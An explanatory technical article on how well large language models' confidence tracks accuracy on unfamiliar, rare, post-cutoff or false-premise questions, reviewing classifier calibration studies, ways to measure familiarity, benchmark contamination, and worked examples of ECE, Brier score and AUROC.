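# Confidence of large language models on out-of-domain and unfamiliar questions

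## Confidence, calibration and how classifiers behave on unfamiliar data

A large language model is a neural network that answers a question by continuing its text, usually fluently, whether or not its training data contained the answer. Researchers therefore try to attach a confidence to each answer, a number from 0 to 1 that is taken as the probability that the answer is correct. An operator can then accept the confident answers and send the rest to a person. Confidence matters most on unfamiliar questions, whose subject, period or type is rare or absent in the training data, but there is also most reason to doubt it on those questions.

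Much of the doubt about language models' confidence on unfamiliar questions comes from research on classifiers, neural networks that choose one label from a fixed list ("cat", "truck", "spam"). Classifiers tend to be overconfident when inputs differ from their training data. Language models share some of the same design, so they might be overconfident too, but they also differ from classifiers in ways that make this inference uncertain.

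### How a language model produces an answer

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into positive probabilities that add up to 1 by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The software around the model picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This takes one or two runs for a one-word answer and thousands for an essay.

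A language model generates text one token at a time without looking up facts. A probability of 0.9 on the token "Canberra" is the probability that this token comes next, which is close to, but not the same as, the probability that Canberra is the right answer. For example, a model could split its probability between "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", which lowers the probability of "Canberra" as the next token even though both responses give the same answer.

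There are four common ways to estimate a language model's confidence in an answer. The first is to calculate it from the token probabilities of the answer. The second is to ask the model the same question many times, with random sampling, and count how often the answers agree in meaning. The third is to ask the model to state how sure it is, as a percentage or in a phrase. The fourth is to train a separate small estimator, on questions with known answers, to predict whether the main model's answer is correct. This estimator is called a calibrator, or a probe if it uses the main model's internal activations.

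### What a good confidence looks like

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well its confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. A model can be perfect on one measure and poor on the other.

Suppose two models answer the same ten questions and each gets eight right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.8, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the two mistakes. Model B gives its eight right answers 0.99 and its two wrong ones 0.95. It is badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 0.98 against an accuracy of 0.8, but discarding every answer below 0.97 removes exactly the two errors. Rescaling would fix B's calibration, but it couldn't help separate A's right answers from its wrong ones,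 because A gives them all the same confidence.

Papers on classifiers often use two measures. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. It is 0 for model A and about 0.2 for model B. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Model A scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and model B scores 1, the maximum.

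### The classifier experiments of 2016 and 2019

A classifier ends in a softmax, as a language model does, but over labels instead of tokens. The largest probability, called the maximum softmax probability, is the obvious measure of its confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested this measure on images, text and speech in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They found that its value was misleading as a probability of being correct, but that it was still useful for ranking answers. A network trained to recognise handwritten digits had an average confidence of 0.91 when given random noise, and 0.86 on real digits that it got wrong. Even so, the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.97 on digits, and 0.93 and 0.87 on two standard sets of small photographs with ten and a hundred classes, respectively.

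They also used the same confidence score to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. AUROC is then the chance that a familiar input has higher confidence than an unfamiliar one. In these tests, text that closely resembled the training data was the hardest to flag. The AUROC was 0.96 for separating scene photographs and noise from the ten-class photographs, and 0.75 for detecting posts from newsgroups left out of training. It was only 0.61 for a grammar tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and then run on weblogs, where its average confidence was 0.93.

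The standard reference on how classifiers behave as data move further from their training data is *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019). They trained classifiers on three kinds of data and then increased the shift in steps. For images, they applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities to CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (a thousand classes). For advertising, they used 37 million records from the company Criteo, where the task is to predict clicks, and replaced category values at random with increasing probability. For text, they trained a small recurrent network on posts from ten newsgroups, then tested it on posts from ten others and on sentences from an unrelated corpus. None of these new texts belonged to a class the network could choose, so the researchers could only measure whether its confidence fell.

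On the images, accuracy dropped and ECE rose as the distortion grew, for every method tested. The advertising models also got worse at ranking clicks above non-clicks, a measure used instead of accuracy because only about a quarter of the records were clicks.

Two of the remedies they compared matter most here. Temperature scaling divides the logits by one constant, chosen on held-out data so that confidence matches accuracy there. An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks trained from different random starting points. The table gives the median ECE over all the shifted versions of each dataset, with the 75th percentile in brackets (a quarter of the versions had a higher ECE).

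| Data | No correction | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.127 (0.288) | 0.049 (0.180) | 0.037 (0.110) |
| ImageNet | 0.102 (0.164) | 0.072 (0.129) | 0.032 (0.053) |
| Criteo advertising | 0.097 (0.135) | 0.113 (0.149) | 0.100 (0.141) |

Temperature scaling helped on images when the shift was small, but its advantage shrank as the shift grew. The temperature is a constant fitted to the network's overconfidence on held-out data from the same source as the training set. If accuracy then falls by thirty points on shifted data and the logits hardly shrink, the same constant leaves most of a thirty-point gap between confidence and accuracy. On the advertising data, temperature scaling did slightly worse than no correction.

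Ensembles did best on most measures. Separately trained networks tend to agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones, so averaging their predictions lowers confidence roughly where it should be lower. Five networks gave most of the benefit, while doubling the width of a single network gave none, which suggests that the gain comes from disagreement between networks rather than from size. Ensembles did not eliminate overconfidence, however. In a further test on bacterial DNA that mixed known and unknown classes, fewer than 65% of the predictions with confidence of 0.9 or more were right, even for the best method.

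### What newer image models changed

The networks were small by present standards (the text model had a single layer of 32 units) and, unlike language models, had no pretraining on large general datasets. This raises the question of whether the result also holds for image models that did have such pretraining.

Satellite image classifiers can become overconfident when the images are degraded. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple classifier on each of 16 frozen image encoders, nearly all of them pretrained, and degraded the test images with synthetic cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five severities. Mean accuracy fell from 0.84 on clean images to 0.34 under cloud of severity 3 and 0.15 at severity 5. Average expected calibration error (ECE) was below 0.04 on clean images, but at cloud severity 5 it ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 depending on the encoder,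 and the error was almost always overconfidence. Motion blur did much less harm. Neither temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean images, nor an ensemble could offset the damage. The ensemble result does not necessarily contradict the 2019 finding, because each ensemble consisted of five small classifiers on one frozen encoder and so had little room to disagree. Encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images became more overconfident under shift than encoders pretrained on everyday photographs.

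*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found an exception on ImageNet. It compared three newer networks with three older ones, and the newer ones were underconfident on familiar images. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while an older, less accurate network had an ECE of 0.038. Under distortion, the newer networks lost accuracy but their ECE fell. On a freshly collected version of the ImageNet test set, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

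Hekler and colleagues' explanation is that shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in every network, which partly offset the newer networks' initial underconfidence. Temperature scaling removed that underconfidence in one of the newer networks, so at the two highest severities its ECE was higher than without scaling. When they fine-tuned such networks on skin-lesion images, calibration error again rose along with classification error.

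Expected calibration error (ECE) does not always rise when classifiers face distribution shift. The finding that their confidence rises relative to accuracy holds up much better, which makes it a better yardstick for language models. Whether that rise harms calibration depends on whether the model was overconfident or underconfident before the shift.

Pretraining generally seems to improve calibration under shift. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as a change of hospital scanner or region. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained networks were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and in both groups ensembles were better calibrated than single models. Adding unrelated images (photographs of textures, about a tenth as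 many as the ordinary calibration images) to the data used to set the temperature improved single models' calibration under shift on every task, but often made it somewhat worse on familiar images. The choice of calibration data affects the result separately from the choice of training data, and the same is true of language models.

### Why confidence can stay high far from the data

One cause is mathematical. Many networks use units that pass a positive input through unchanged and turn a negative one into zero (ReLU units). Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, start from the known fact that such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and that inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input, *f*ₖ(*x*) = *v*ₖ·*x* + *a*ₖ. Now take any input *x* and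 multiply it by a growing number α. Beyond some point α*x* stays in one region for good, and there the gap between the winning class *k* and any other class *r* is

α(*v*ₖ − *v*ᵣ)·*x* + (*a*ₖ − *a*ᵣ),

which grows in proportion to α. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88, a gap of 4 gives 0.98, and a gap of 8 gives 0.9997. Confidence therefore approaches 1 in directions where the network has never seen an example. The proof needs only that no two classes have identical coefficients *v* in the region. Dividing by a temperature does not help, since a growing gap divided by a constant still grows. A change to the network can: *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the output, and far from the data this class takes over the probability.

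Hein and colleagues note that their theorem requires inputs that can grow without bound, which pixel values cannot do. Text cannot either, because it consists of tokens from a fixed list.

In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) attribute more of softmax confidence's failures on realistic inputs to overlap, which occurs when the network maps an unfamiliar image to the same place as a familiar one. Nothing computed from the last layer can then tell the two apart. Usually, though, confidence does drop on unfamiliar images. A deep network keeps the features that separate its training classes and discards most of the rest. An unfamiliar image usually has few of those features, so the activations in the last layer are weak or oddly combined and confidence falls, which is why maximum softmax probability works as well as it does. In their tests on five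 image datasets, overlap reduced AUROC by 0.074, while runaway confidence and confusion between the training classes together reduced it by 0.042. In a network pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned, both reductions were close to zero.

Whether this carries over to language models is a guess. A model might well represent an invented drug name built from ordinary pharmaceutical syllables much like real drug names, and so answer questions about it with similar confidence. But language models have had far more pretraining than any network in that study. Pearce and colleagues also measured only how well confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar images, not how well calibrated it is.

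### Three sets of data instead of one

For a classifier trained from scratch, it is fairly clear that "unfamiliar" means unlike the training set. The meaning is less clear for a language model, because it is trained on at least two bodies of data and its confidence may depend on a third.

The largest of the three bodies of data is the pretraining corpus, a collection of web pages, books and code on which the model learns to predict the next token. It contains little or nothing from after a date called the training cutoff. Post-training data are much smaller and consist of example conversations and ratings of answers, which developers use to teach the model to respond helpfully and, sometimes, to admit ignorance. The third body is the data used to calibrate the model's confidence, such as the questions for training a calibrator or setting a temperature.

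A question can lie outside one training distribution and well inside another. For a question in Portuguese about contract law, the pretraining corpus probably contains a good deal of relevant text and the post-training conversations perhaps a little, but the training data of a calibrator trained on English trivia will contain nothing like it. Conversely, a trivia question about last month's football results looks exactly like the calibrator's training questions, but its answer is nowhere in the pretraining corpus.

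Papers on language models often use the term "distribution shift" without specifying which data the shift is measured from. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026), a typical case, fine-tunes Llama3-8B on easy school science questions, then tests its calibration on harder science questions and common-sense questions. These differ from the fine-tuning data but hardly from the pretraining corpus, which must have contained plenty of school science. Good calibration on them is therefore little evidence of good calibration on questions about which the model has never read anything.

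Two further differences weaken the comparison. Distorting a photograph almost always makes it harder to classify, but moving a language model from one subject to another may raise its accuracy as easily as lower it, so a change in ECE between subjects can reflect accuracy more than confidence. A language model can also write that it does not know, whereas an ordinary classifier has no label for that.

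Five kinds of unfamiliar question follow from all this.

| Kind of question | Example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| New subject or language | A contract-law question in Portuguese, scored by a calibrator trained on English trivia | Similar questions in the post-training or calibration data, and sometimes in pretraining |
| Rare fact | The birthplace of a minor nineteenth-century botanist | Enough mentions in the pretraining corpus |
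| Later date | The winner of an election held after the training cutoff | Any mention in the pretraining corpus |
| Nonexistent entity | The side effects of a drug that somebody made up | A fact to be right about |
| False premise | The year in which Einstein won his second Nobel Prize (he won one) | A true answer to the question as put |

The first three kinds of question have correct answers, so one can compare confidence with accuracy, as Ovadia and colleagues did with distorted images, though accuracy on questions about later events may be close to zero. Questions about invented things and questions with false premises resemble their other test, which used newsgroup posts and stray sentences that fit none of the labels. Every direct answer to these questions is wrong, and the right response is to decline or to correct the question. One can still check whether confidence is lower than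 on ordinary questions, and by how much.

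## How to tell whether a question is unfamiliar to a model

Sorting a question into one of these kinds requires some knowledge of the model's training data, which most developers do not publish. Researchers therefore infer familiarity by using the subject's popularity as a stand-in, measuring how well the model predicts the text, asking the model, or searching a public corpus, which is the only one of these methods that examines training text directly.

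### Searching a public corpus

A few developers release their pretraining data. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, published Dolma, a corpus of about three trillion tokens, alongside its OLMo models. To avoid reading a whole corpus for each query, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built an index that can count any phrase in 1.4 trillion tokens in under 20 milliseconds on average. They also indexed Dolma and put a search page online.

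The index is a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Suppose the corpus is the word "banana". The texts starting at its six letters, in alphabetical order, are *a*, *ana*, *anana*, *banana*, *na* and *nana*. The two that begin with "an" are next to each other, so the software can count them by finding the first and last entries that begin with "an". It finds these by repeatedly halving the list, so doubling the corpus adds only about one step. The real index works on tokens instead of letters.

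Finding a phrase in the corpus doesn't show that the corpus contains the fact being asked about. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) therefore counts documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where the poet Dante was born. When fewer than five documents mentioned both, counts of the subject alone or the answer alone no longer tracked whether models answered correctly. The joint count is still rough. Of 300 such documents that the researchers read, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

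Finding no matches for a name in a training corpus does not prove that the corpus never mentions its subject, partly because exact search misses other ways of writing the name. *Counting Clues* (2025) searched for four spellings of each medical diagnosis, including one with a leading space and one in lower case. *LMEnt* (2025) found that searching for names turned up fewer mentions of all but the most common entities than a method that looks for the entity behind the name. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) counted mentions in the Pile, an older open corpus, for 30,560 pairings of a fact with a name for its subject. They kept the 4,284 pairings with at least one recorded mention of the subject under that name and dropped the rest, because a zero might mean only that the software had failed to recognise a mention.

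A second problem is that the model under test may have learned from a different corpus. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) applied counts from Dolma to Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, although nobody outside their developers knows how far their training data overlap with Dolma. This approach has some support, since Kandpal and colleagues found that ranking trivia questions by number of relevant documents gave nearly the same order in five corpora, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. But most of those questions had between a hundred and a hundred thousand relevant documents. If a subject appears on a single web page, one crawl may include that page and another may not. Finding no matches in Dolma is therefore fair evidence that a question is unfamiliar to a model trained on Dolma, but weak evidence for any other model. The same caution applies to tests that depend on a name being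 invented and use corpus search, such as PhantomBench.

### Popularity as a stand-in

When a model's training data is private, most researchers estimate how familiar a question is from the number of views of its subject's Wikipedia page. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) used this measure for PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about subjects from famous to obscure, covering 16 kinds of fact, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. Among the ten models tested, the correlation between the logarithm of page views and a right answer was roughly 0.4 for the strongest, a version of GPT-3, and 0.1 for one of the smallest. Larger models were more accurate mainly on questions about popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-3 was right 19% of the time and GPT-Neo 20B, a much weaker model, was right 16% of the time.

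Kandpal and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted relevant documents in the training data. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of trivia questions with about ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those with about ten thousand. To check that the number of documents was the cause, they trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, and was poor both times on questions that had few.

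Both studies date from 2022 and tested models that are now long out of date. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) repeated the comparison on longer answers from newer models. Factual accuracy still rose strongly with popularity, and two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, were about twice as accurate on popular subjects as on rare ones. GPT-5 was the most accurate at every level of popularity.

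*Beyond Questions* (2026) found that the effect of a subject's popularity depends on the model. It measured popularity by the number of statements about a subject in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and compared three levels. From the least to the most popular subjects, GPT-5.4's recall (the share of the known facts that it produced) rose from 0.34 to 0.47, but its precision (the share of its statements that were right) fell from 0.69 to 0.62. Both rose for DeepSeek V3.2, while Llama 4 Scout's recall stayed near 0.09. For GPT-5.4, rarity therefore predicted lower recall but not lower precision.

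Page views can separate famous subjects from obscure ones, but they can't reliably show which of two obscure subjects a model has read more about. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted mentions of 2,000 entities in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train OLMo 3. The rank correlation between mentions and page views averaged 0.76 over all the entities but only 0.10 among the rarest, and it was about zero for rare people and places. The sample exaggerates this contrast somewhat, because it included only the 200 most and 200 least mentioned entities of each type.

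A subject's popularity is not enough to tell whether a particular question about it is unfamiliar to a model. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), 95% of answers about the least viewed subjects were wrong, as were 48% of answers about the most viewed.

### How well the model predicts the text

If a model gives its token probabilities, one can measure how well it predicts a passage without any corpus. The usual measure is perplexity. For a passage of *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, each given the tokens before it, perplexity is

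exp(−(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*).

Text like the training data usually has low perplexity, which means the model predicts it well. A model that gives every token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. A similar calculation can be done on a name alone. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared the average log-probability that 22 models gave to entities' names with the entities' Wikipedia page views, and found a mean rank correlation of 0.70.

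Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, measured how well models compress text. This is equivalent to measuring perplexity, because a model that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits. They collected text from each month of 2017 to 2023. LLaMA-65B, trained mostly on web pages from 2017 to 2020, compressed Wikipedia articles to about 3.6% of their original size for 2017 to 2022 and to 4.7% for 2023. Wikipedia text from after the cutoff was harder to predict, and this effect can be used to estimate a model's real cutoff date. But research papers from 2023 compressed just as well as older ones, to 8.4%. Li and colleagues suggest that academic style had changed little. The papers' findings were presumably new, so perplexity can be low because the writing style is familiar, even when the facts are not.

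Perplexity is more informative for comparing texts of the same type. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) compared only abstracts of papers published after the models' cutoffs. Replacing words with synonyms moved perplexity by less than half a standard deviation, so in that setting perplexity depended on more than wording.

Low perplexity does not show that a text is true, either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves, for a wide class of language models, that if a model is confident and right on some sufficiently long input, it also makes a wrong prediction with almost the lowest possible perplexity on another input.

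Embedding distance is another option when the known data are available. Software converts each question into a list of numbers (an embedding) so that questions with similar content get similar numbers, then measures how far a new question is from its nearest neighbours in the known set. This suits a calibrator because its developer has the questions it was trained on. For the calibrator trained on English trivia, this method would flag the contract-law question in Portuguese but miss the one about last month's football results.

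### Asking the model

The quickest check is to ask the model whether it knows the subject, and its answer is informative. Mozafari and colleagues had OLMo models judge which of two entities was more popular. For the rarest entities, the larger model's judgements had a rank correlation of 0.31 with the number of mentions in its training data, three times the figure for page views.

Self-report is circular, however, as a way to choose questions for a test of confidence. Suppose a model is asked whether it can answer each of 100 questions about botanists who are absent from its training data, and it answers yes for 40. A researcher who sorts the questions by these replies will label those 40 familiar and keep the other 60 as the unfamiliar set. The model's stated confidence and accuracy will both be low on the 60, so it will look well calibrated on unfamiliar questions because the sorting removed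 the cases in which it was overconfident. Perplexity has a milder form of the same problem when the confidence being tested also comes from token probabilities.

A wrong answer doesn't reliably show that a question is unfamiliar to a model. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues found in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) that frontier models had stored nearly all the facts in their test but often failed to retrieve them. Letting the models reason before answering recovered a substantial share of the facts they had missed. Nishida and colleagues found that changing only the name in a question could turn a right answer into a wrong one. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but answered "actor" for Jack Back, a pseudonym of his.

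### Unfamiliar questions and hard questions

A question's unfamiliarity is different from its difficulty. Counting the days between the first Moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall takes careful arithmetic, even though both dates are well known. The nationality of an obscure botanist is easy to guess if the botanist has a plainly Finnish name.

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts were harder in themselves. People given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, whereas the models did worst on them. Mallen and colleagues found that accuracy on questions about countries was high and had no clear relation to popularity, which they attributed to guessing.

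When the options are fixed, one can correct a model's accuracy for guessing. *CLADE* (2026) asked a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to pick the right disease for a drug from five options. When the drug's Wikipedia article did not name the disease, the model was right 25.1% of the time, against 20% by chance. If it knows a share *k* of the facts and guesses the rest, its accuracy is *k* + 0.2(1 − *k*), which gives *k* = (0.251 − 0.2)/0.8, or about 6%, and means that about three-quarters of its right answers were guesses.

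Studies that change familiarity and difficulty together can't show which one harmed calibration. The table uses invented numbers to show how far confidence would exceed accuracy under two explanations.

| Questions | Example | Excess if unfamiliarity is the cause | Excess if difficulty is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and easy | The capital of France | 0 | 0 |
| Familiar and hard | Days between the Moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall | 0 | 0.30 |
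| Unfamiliar and easy | Nationality of the botanist with the Finnish name | 0.30 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar and hard | The town where that botanist was born | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A study that compares only capitals with obscure birthplaces finds an excess of 0 for capitals and 0.30 for obscure birthplaces under either explanation. Only the two middle rows separate the explanations. Asking for the birthplaces of both famous and obscure people also helps, because it changes familiarity but not the form of the question.

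### When a benchmark stops being unfamiliar

Familiarity also changes over time. A benchmark (a standard set of test questions) may be new to every model when it appears, but web crawls then pick it up and later models train on it. Researchers call this contamination.

*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) searched several open corpora for questions from 24 benchmarks. It split each question into overlapping 50-character strings and counted the question as contaminated if at least 80% of them appeared somewhere in the corpus. The table gives the percentage of contaminated questions in five of the benchmarks.

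| Benchmark | The Pile (to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (to 2022) | One web crawl, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0 | 0.2 | 5.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |

The figure for AIME 2024 amounts to three problems out of 30. In all three corpora, most contaminated questions appeared with the right answer in the benchmark's own format. The search finds only exact, case-sensitive matches, so it misses reworded questions. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which contamination raised accuracy on MMLU and a similar Chinese benchmark by 7% to 14%, even when only the questions had leaked.

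Contamination can make confidence look more reliable on new subjects than it is. If a researcher trains a calibrator on trivia and tests it on MMLU's law questions, the subject is new to the calibrator, but the main model may have memorised more than a quarter of the questions. It will probably answer those confidently and correctly, so the results will be better than they would be on law questions written after the model was trained.

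Choosing a benchmark published after the model's cutoff removes most of the risk that the model saw the questions in training, provided the stated cutoff is accurate. Some risk remains because authors often take questions from older web pages. Xu and colleagues traced some of the contamination in MMLU to online sources that happened to contain the same questions. Searching for a few distinctive phrases from the questions is therefore worthwhile even for a new benchmark.

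## Comparing confidence across subjects where accuracy differs

A model usually gets a smaller share of unfamiliar questions right than familiar ones, and lower accuracy alone changes most measures of confidence. A model can therefore look worse calibrated on contract law than on trivia even if it assigns confidence in the same way to both.

### The formulas

Suppose a model answers *n* questions. Answer *i* has confidence *c*ᵢ, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Accuracy, *a*, is the mean of the *y*ᵢ. Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy, so a negative value means underconfidence:

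overconfidence = (*c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ)/*n* − *a*

To calculate ECE, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, for example 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1. Bin *k* holds *n*ₖ answers with accuracy accₖ and mean confidence confₖ. Summing over the bins,

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*n*) × |accₖ − confₖ|

ECE uses the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so a given ECE can come from overconfidence, underconfidence or a mixture, as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) points out. If confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, ECE equals overconfidence.

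The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = ((*c*₁ − *y*₁)² + … + (*c*ₙ − *y*ₙ)²)/*n*

A right answer with confidence 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81. If an answer with confidence *c* has probability *p* of being right, its expected contribution is *p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*², which is smallest when *c* = *p*. Statisticians call a score proper when, as here, giving the true probability as the confidence produces the best expected score.

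AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + half the tied pairs) / (right answers × wrong answers)

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts. If each group *k* contains the answers with one particular confidence,

Brier = Σ (*n*ₖ/*n*)(confₖ − accₖ)² − Σ (*n*ₖ/*n*)(accₖ − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*)

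The first sum is reliability, which is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model. The second is resolution, which is large when some confidence levels have much higher accuracy than others. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on accuracy and is 0.25 when half the answers are right and 0.09 when 90% or 10% are right.

### A worked example

A model answers 100 questions in each of two subjects, giving each answer a confidence of either 0.95 or 0.70. In subject A, 76 of the 80 answers given 0.95 are right, and 14 of the 20 given 0.70 are right. In subject B, 20 of the 40 answers given 0.95 are right, and 10 of the 60 given 0.70 are right.

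Calibration in A is perfect, since 76 of the 80 answers with confidence 0.95 are correct (95%), as are 14 of the 20 with confidence 0.70 (70%). In B, answers with confidence 0.95 have an accuracy of 0.50, a gap of 0.45, and those with confidence 0.70 have an accuracy of 0.167, a gap of 0.533. The ECE in B is therefore 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.533 = 0.50.

In A, the 76 right answers at 0.95 confidence add 0.0025 each to the sum of squared errors and the 4 wrong ones add 0.9025 each, for a total of 3.8. The 14 right answers at 0.70 add 0.09 each and the 6 wrong ones add 0.49 each, for a total of 4.2. The Brier score is the sum divided by the number of answers, (3.8 + 4.2)/100 = 0.080. The same calculation for B gives (18.1 + 25.4)/100 = 0.435.

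AUROC hardly differs between the subjects. A has 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, which make 900 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 76 × 6 = 456 pairs, and the two are tied in 76 × 4 + 14 × 6 = 388. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (456 + 194)/900 = 0.72. B has 30 × 70 = 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,000 of them and 900 are ties, so AUROC is 1,450/2,100 = 0.69.

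Replacing B's two confidence levels with the accuracy observed at each, 0.50 and 0.17, lowers the Brier score from 0.435 to 0.183. AUROC does not change because the order of the answers stays the same.

| Measure | A | B | B after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.252 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
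| Uncertainty | 0.090 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Brier score | 0.080 | 0.435 | 0.183 |
| Brier skill | 0.11 | −1.07 | 0.13 |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The model's confidence ranked its answers about as well on B as on A, but the confidence values no longer matched its accuracy. Reliability accounts for 0.252 of B's Brier score of 0.435, so recalibration could remove 58% of the score. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) recommends reporting this share because, unlike ECE, it has a clear interpretation. The last column shows how much information the confidence contained. Rescaling B required the answers to its questions, so an operator new to the subject could not have obtained those numbers in advance.

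Brier skill corrects for the uncertainty term. It compares the Brier score with the score of someone who gives every answer a confidence equal to the subject's accuracy, which is *a*(1 − *a*):

Brier skill = 1 − Brier / (*a*(1 − *a*))

A skill of 1 is perfect, and a skill of 0 is no better than always stating the average accuracy. B's rescaled Brier score is more than twice A's, but its skill is slightly higher. Before rescaling, B's skill was far below 0, so the model's confidence scored much worse than a constant confidence of 0.30 would have.

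### When only accuracy changes

Subjects A and B differ in more than accuracy. Only accuracy changes if subject A gains wrong answers in the same proportions, 40% at confidence 0.95 and 60% at 0.70, until it has 90 of them. The right answers stay the same, so accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.50.

| Measure | Accuracy 0.90 | Accuracy 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0 | 0.36 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.36 |
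| Brier score | 0.080 | 0.336 |
| Brier skill | 0.11 | −0.34 |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Only AUROC is the same in both columns, because it depends on how confidence is distributed among the right answers and among the wrong ones, not on how many there are of each. The Brier score rises partly because the uncertainty term rises from 0.09 to 0.25. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have a worse Brier score in the harder subject unless its resolution also rose.

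ECE can also improve when accuracy falls. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.80, its ECE is 0.15 at an accuracy of 0.95, zero at 0.80 and 0.30 at 0.50. Hekler and colleagues found something similar in the newer image networks they tested, which were underconfident before the shift.

AUROC does not settle every comparison between subjects, because a harder subject often changes the distribution of confidence too. *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure*, a simulation study, found that on harder cases nurses were more overconfident and worse at telling their correct judgments from their incorrect ones. A lower AUROC in a harder subject may therefore reflect its difficulty rather than anything particular to the subject.

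AUROC also takes no account of how uncertain it is, before confidence is known, whether an answer is right. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, measured the share of this uncertainty that disappears once confidence is known. He divided the information that confidence gives about correctness by the entropy of correctness, which is greatest when accuracy is 50%. In the worked example, this share is about 14% in A and 10% in B. He applied the measure to four open models with seven to nine billion parameters, on 5,000 trivia questions and 3,000 search-engine questions. On the trivia questions, the share ranged from 15% for Gemma 2, the most accurate model, to 30% for the base version of Llama 3, the least accurate. It was lowest in science and technology for all four models. Unlike accuracy, the share ranked the models in the same order as the accuracy they would gain by declining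 to give their least confident answers.

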